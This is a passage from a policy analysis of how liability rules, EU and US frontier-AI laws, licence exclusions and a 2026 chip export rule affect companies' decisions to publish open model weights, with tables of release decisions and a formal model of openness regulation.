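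The implant exemption is a better model for a developer whose harmless weights someone else made dangerous than for one that published a dangerous model. Teflon became harmful because Vitek put it in a jaw, while in the hospital case the model's strong hacking skills came from its developer. DuPont could also refuse to supply a particular implant maker, which an open developer can't do. Implant patients had at least chosen to have surgery, unlike the victims in the hospital case. Start-ups that lost an American model could turn to a Chinese one, whereas implant makers struggled to replace their materials, so the loss of innovation might be smaller. Galasso and Luo measured patents and not injuries, so their result doesn't show whether the country was better or worse off.

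### Strict liability, negligence and safe harbors

Lawmakers who want to change the result in the hospital case have three main options, and careful testing before release matters differently under each.

| Rule | When the developer pays | Value of careful testing to the developer | Likely effect on open releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | Whenever its model caused the harm, even if it was careful | Makes an attack less likely but is no defence | Fewest releases, especially by developers that earn little from them |
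| Negligence | Only if it failed to take reasonable care | A defence, if a court agrees that it was enough | Depends on how predictable courts are |
| Safe harbor | Only if it failed to meet conditions set in advance | A reliable defence | Most releases, if the conditions are affordable |

Supporters of strict liability argue that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, like blasting or storing explosives, and that victims can't prove carelessness when the company holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute makes both arguments in a second model bill. The argument about evidence is weaker for open models because a victim's experts can download the weights and test them, although they still can't see what the developer knew before publishing. The comparison with explosives also fits existing law badly. Courts usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that stay dangerous even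 when everyone involved is careful, but the hospital attack happened because someone deliberately misused the model.

Strict liability has an advantage over negligence because it makes a developer consider whether to publish a model at all. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution can ignore the remaining danger, and will publish even if that danger outweighs the benefits. Whether to publish is the right question for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but strict liability mostly creates legal costs when applied to a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop and adds little to what people can already do.

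A safe harbor gives developers more certainty, which matters a great deal because they can't undo a release. Its conditions could include worst-case tests of modified versions, independent review and a period of restricted access, all of which an open developer can complete before releasing the weights. The conditions would be hard to keep up to date. Someone writing them in 2025 would not have anticipated an open model that matches Mythos at hacking, and a developer that released one would still have been protected if it met the conditions. Congress could reduce this problem by making the protection expire for new releases unless a regulator renews the conditions each year.

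A safe harbor also leaves the families able to sue only the start-up and the attacker. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares lawsuits and conditional immunity with no-fault compensation, in which victims are paid without proving who was careless, and suggests that governments look at combining them. Governments could pair immunity for developers that test properly with a fund for victims of serious attacks. If a levy on AI revenue financed the fund, closed developers and inference hosts would pay almost all of it, while a levy on training compute would also reach companies that give their models away.

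## Whether regulation has changed what companies release

The record up to December 2026 shows no decline in companies' publication of weights, although opponents of frontier-model laws predict that the laws will cause one. Google and Meta have published strong open models since California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. In the clearest case of a company blaming regulation for withholding weights, Meta refused to license some Llama models to European developers, but it announced this about a year before the EU's duties applied.

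This is weak evidence that the laws have no effect, because they are new and cover few open models, and nobody knows what companies would have published without them.

### A theory of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that reward openness, such as the EU's exemption for open-source models. In the paper, a developer called the "generalist" has a finished general-purpose model and chooses how open to make it. Openness runs from 0 to 1, where near 0 means only selling access to the model and 1 means publishing everything and allowing any use. Another company, the "specialist", then fine-tunes the model for a particular field, and the two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue.

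The regulator sets a threshold, which is how open a model must be to count as open source, and a penalty for models that fall short. The penalty can be a fine, but it can also be the cost of paperwork that open-source developers don't have to do. The generalist's payoff is

(*εω* + *δ*(1 − *ω*))*α*₁ − *α*₀*ω* − *cα*₁(1 − *ω*) − *p*

where *ω* is openness, *α*₀ is the model's original quality and *α*₁ its quality after fine-tuning. The generalist receives a share *δ* of the revenue from closed access and a reputational gain *ε* from openness. It pays *c* to run the model, and pays the penalty *p* only if *ω* is below the threshold. Opening the model costs the generalist revenue and the work of a safe, documented release, but it saves on hosting and lets the specialist improve the model more.

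The table shows the payoffs, in thousandths, that these formulas give for a weak model (*α*₀ = 0.1, *ε* = 0.1, *c* = 0.01) with the revenue share fixed at half. Without any rule, the generalist would keep the model closed and earn 49.

| Threshold for counting as open | Payoff from meeting it | Penalty needed to make the generalist meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 46 | About 3 |
| 0.5 | 34 | About 15 |
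| 0.8 | 1 | About 48 |
| 1 | −41 | None works, and a penalty above 49 makes it withdraw the model |

With a penalty of 10, the generalist meets a threshold of 0.2. If the regulator raises the threshold to 0.5, the generalist closes the model and pays the penalty. A stricter definition of open source can therefore reduce openness. Raising the threshold further to 0.8 has no additional effect.

Rules have less influence on better models because those models earn more when closed. To make the generalist meet even the 0.2 threshold, a penalty has to exceed about 6% of the closed payoff for the weak model, but more than half of it for a model ten times as good. When Qiu and colleagues also let the revenue share respond to the rule, they find that some rules leave both companies better off for weak models, while for strong models a rule can at most shift money from the generalist to the specialist.

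The theory is less informative about frontier laws because its penalty applies only to closed models, while frontier laws cover open models too. Under the release rule described earlier, these laws would lead a company to close a model only if they cost open developers more than closed ones. Qiu and colleagues don't model that case, and they acknowledge leaving out safety risks and competition between generalists.

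Constantin (2026) argues in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the EU's exemption is designed for the kind of choice Meta made in October 2026, when it kept Muse Wonder closed and published the weaker Muse Spark Open. But Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify because of the restrictions in its licence. Meta chose not to remove them, so it apparently valued the exemption less than the revenue those restrictions protect.

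### Licences that exclude Europe

In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. The licence terms for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 then withheld rights to any multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* found that Hugging Face also blocked downloads of the multimodal Llama 3.2 models from the EU.

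Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* exempts people who only use a product containing the models from the exclusion. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* adds that a company based outside the EU can sell such products there and can have staff in its European offices build them. An American start-up could therefore sell customers in Berlin a Llama-based image tool that a Berlin start-up could not legally build.

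Privacy law explains Meta's exclusion of European developers from Llama 4 better than the AI Act does. IO+, a Dutch technology site, supposed that the Act's transparency and compliance rules were the reason. Meta may have been preparing for those rules, which did not yet apply, but they also cover text models, which Meta continued to license in Europe. Privacy law gives a reason to single out multimodal models like Llama 4, because photographs often show identifiable people. It isn't a complete explanation, since Meta planned to release the same models in Britain, where data protection law is similar. Meta may have been more worried about how EU regulators would apply the law than about its wording.

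Bargaining is a more plausible motive for the exclusion than fear of distillation. Meta wanted looser European rules, and withholding the models let it show European politicians a downside of regulation while Llama-based products could still reach European customers. Fear of distillation doesn't explain the exclusion, because companies everywhere else could still download the models, and from Llama 3.1 onwards Meta allowed developers to train other models on Llama's answers.

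The Chinese technology company Tencent excluded more places. Its January 2025 licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 did not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). Tencent used the same exclusion for an image generator that September. The AI Act alone can't explain the list, because Britain has no equivalent law. All three places do have strict data protection laws.

Tencent dropped the exclusion in 2026 for Hy3, a language model with 295 billion parameters. The preview released in April had geographical limits, but Tencent released the full version worldwide under Apache 2.0 and is now working with a South Korean company to offer it in that country. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that the limits had hindered adoption. The preview and the full version were the same basic model, and the EU's duties applied to both, so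 competition for developers is a more likely reason for the change than regulation.

Meta also appears to have stopped excluding Europeans. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has no regional limits, and *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) mentions none among the restrictive terms of Muse Spark Open's licence. Meta released both models, which handle images, after the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act. If the Act's strictness had caused the earlier exclusion, one would expect Meta to have kept it. Uncertainty about the Act's requirements might still have caused the exclusion. By 2026 the Commission had published guidelines, a code of practice and a template for describing training data, so Meta could predict those requirements much better.

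### Meta's refusal to sign the EU code

When Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said Europe was on the wrong path. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, so the refusal reflects its opinion of the code and is not evidence that it decided to withhold a model.

Meta kept releasing models in Europe. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives 8 April 2026 as the date it placed Muse Spark on the EU market, the same day the model launched in the United States. The document follows the Commission's template for the training-data summary that the Act requires. AIAL's independent evaluation, *Muse Spark* (2026), gave the summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary scored worst on synthetic and other data, with 16% for transparency and 0% for usefulness.

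Muse Spark was closed at the time, but developers of open models must provide the same kind of summary. The Act has therefore slightly changed what Meta discloses about its training data, but there is no comparable sign that it has changed which weights Meta publishes.

### Releases before and after the laws took effect

The table sets some prominent decisions beside the legal changes closest to them.

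| Legal change | What companies did around that time |
| --- | --- |
| California's legislature debated SB 1047 in 2024, and the governor vetoed it in September | Meta published Llama 3.1 in July, and withheld the multimodal Llama 3.2 models from EU developers in September |
| EU duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025 | OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August |
| SB 53 took effect in January 2026 | In April, Google published Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 and Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model |
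| The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 | Meta published Muse Glimmer on 10 August and Muse Spark Open on 15 October |

The claim that regulation encourages open releases, which a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest, is no more convincing than the claim that it discourages them. OpenAI must have planned gpt-oss long before August 2025. Models improve every year, so later releases would probably have been stronger under any law.

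Comparing companies at the same moment is more informative. Google and Meta faced the same laws in April 2026 and made opposite choices about what to release. Meta reversed its choice within four months, although SB 53 had not changed and EU enforcement had become stricter. Meta's commercial position and the quality of competing Chinese open models also changed over those months.

SB 53 could hardly have affected most of these decisions, because even Muse Spark Open may fall below its compute threshold. If no American company was about to publish weights above the threshold, the law had no open release to prevent. It could still have discouraged a company from training a larger open model, but a list of published models wouldn't reveal that.

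Meta's stated reasons for keeping models closed don't include SB 53 or the AI Act. According to Constantin, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in October that the company would generally keep its most powerful models closed because of "both safety and capabilities". "Safety" could include a fear of lawsuits, but Meta had no obvious reason to hide a legal obstacle. Fortune reported that Mark Zuckerberg had asked Washington in August to remove "the hurdles" facing American open models, and a specific example would have helped his case.

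Companies may also keep their best models closed for fear of copying, because a competitor with the weights can generate training data without paying for access or risking a blocked account. Lambert notes that the conditions in Muse Spark Open's licence also cover the model's outputs, which makes it unclear whether developers can legally train other models on those outputs. Meta had relaxed its rules on this for Llama 3.1, so it seems to have become more protective, though no law required it to.

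Counts of open releases also depend on whether researchers count promises.

| Announcement in 2026 | What had happened by 17 October |
| --- | --- |
| April: Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include open models | Meta had published Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open |
| August: Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in the next few weeks | It had published a version with extra safety training, after 66 days |
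| September: Meta was undecided about Muse Spark 1.3 | It had not published the weights |
| October: Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 | It had not published the weights |
| October: Wang said that Meta's best models would generally stay closed | Muse Wonder was closed |

Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, points out that Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 only five days after launching it as a closed model. Someone counting releases that week could have recorded it as either open or closed. The safety training seems to have reduced the model's ability only slightly. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is very probably a modified Muse Spark 1.2, which would mean it lost only one point on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. If that is right, extra safety work before release delays a model more than it weakens it, though Meta hasn't said how much of the 66 days that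 work took.

### Whether developers turn to Chinese models

Critics of American regulation expect developers to switch to Chinese models if American companies publish less. A similar shift has already happened for reasons other than regulation. Meta's last Llama models disappointed users and its next model was closed, while Chinese companies kept publishing. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models that are better than any Western one available before Meta and the American start-up Reflection announced new models in October 2026. By then, American businesses such as Airbnb had adopted Chinese models, mainly because they were cheap and good.

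Many developers apparently prefer Western open models. Lambert finds that these models attract far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. A law that stopped a strong American release would therefore probably push some developers towards models they like less. Others would pay for a closed model, depending on its price and how much they needed the weights.

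American frontier laws would do little to stop that switch. Even New York's act would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer, and none of the state laws bars American businesses from using the weights. Blocking the release of an American model would protect people more if no open model matched it, because then nobody could download a substitute.

Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open's performance above GLM-5.2 and below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He considers it good enough for many businesses but warns that its complicated licence may limit its adoption. If American companies replace Chinese models with it over the next year, reversing their earlier shift, that would be evidence that the supply of American models affects how much these companies rely on Chinese ones.

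### The November 2026 chip rule

A US export rule could reduce the number of open models more than any frontier law, although it doesn't regulate model releases. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

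*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. With one release a year instead of one every six months, its newest major model would be six months old on average instead of three. If other developers didn't release comparable models in the meantime, users of open models would fall about three months further behind on average, a large change when open models trail closed ones by about four months.

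This forecast comes from a company with an interest in the rule, and it assumes a complete loss of access. It will also be hard to test by watching for a slowdown in releases, because researchers could easily mistake an ordinary pause for an effect of the rule. On 17 October, a month before the rule took effect, Lambert was already asking why Moonshot and Z.ai had released nothing major since the summer. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro before the end of the month.

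If Chinese releases slowed, American open models would face less competition for users. But the slowdown might also make American companies less willing to publish weights, if Habibi is right that companies have more reason to stay closed when they are further ahead of the best open model.

### Data that could isolate the effect of the law

The best evidence would be a list of every model that companies trained above a legal threshold, including those they never released. The European Commission may have part of this list, because developers must notify it when a model's training passes 10^25 operations. If it published anonymous totals, researchers could calculate what share of these models became open-weight and whether that share fell after August 2025.

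Small numbers would still make a real change hard to distinguish from chance. If companies trained 20 such models a year and the number released with open weights fell from six one year to three the next, the open share would have halved. But with only nine open models across the two years, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large more than a fifth of the time. Researchers would need several years of data, or a measure that captures more than whether a company published the weights. They could measure the delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights, since a law that requires more testing might lengthen the delay without preventing the release.

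Researchers could also check whether open models cluster just below a law's compute threshold. If developers trained many open models with slightly less than 10^26 operations and few with slightly more, and closed models did not follow this pattern, the law would be a likely cause. Researchers would need developers to disclose their training compute, which many don't.

State laws are unlikely to provide a useful comparison. New York's and Illinois's laws start a year after California's, but a company can't publish weights in California alone, so its decision covers all three states. Licences that exclude a region, like Meta's for its multimodal Llama models, are more promising. If EU developers turned to Alibaba's image models more than British developers did after September 2024, the difference would help measure how much developers switch to Chinese models when an American one is unavailable.

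Internal records could show why a company published or withheld a model's weights. Congressional committees have already obtained evaluation records from companies that use Chinese models, and could ask developers for records of their release decisions. Documents written before a decision would be more reliable than later statements, because companies have an incentive to blame regulation if they want weaker rules, or to credit safety if they want to look responsible.
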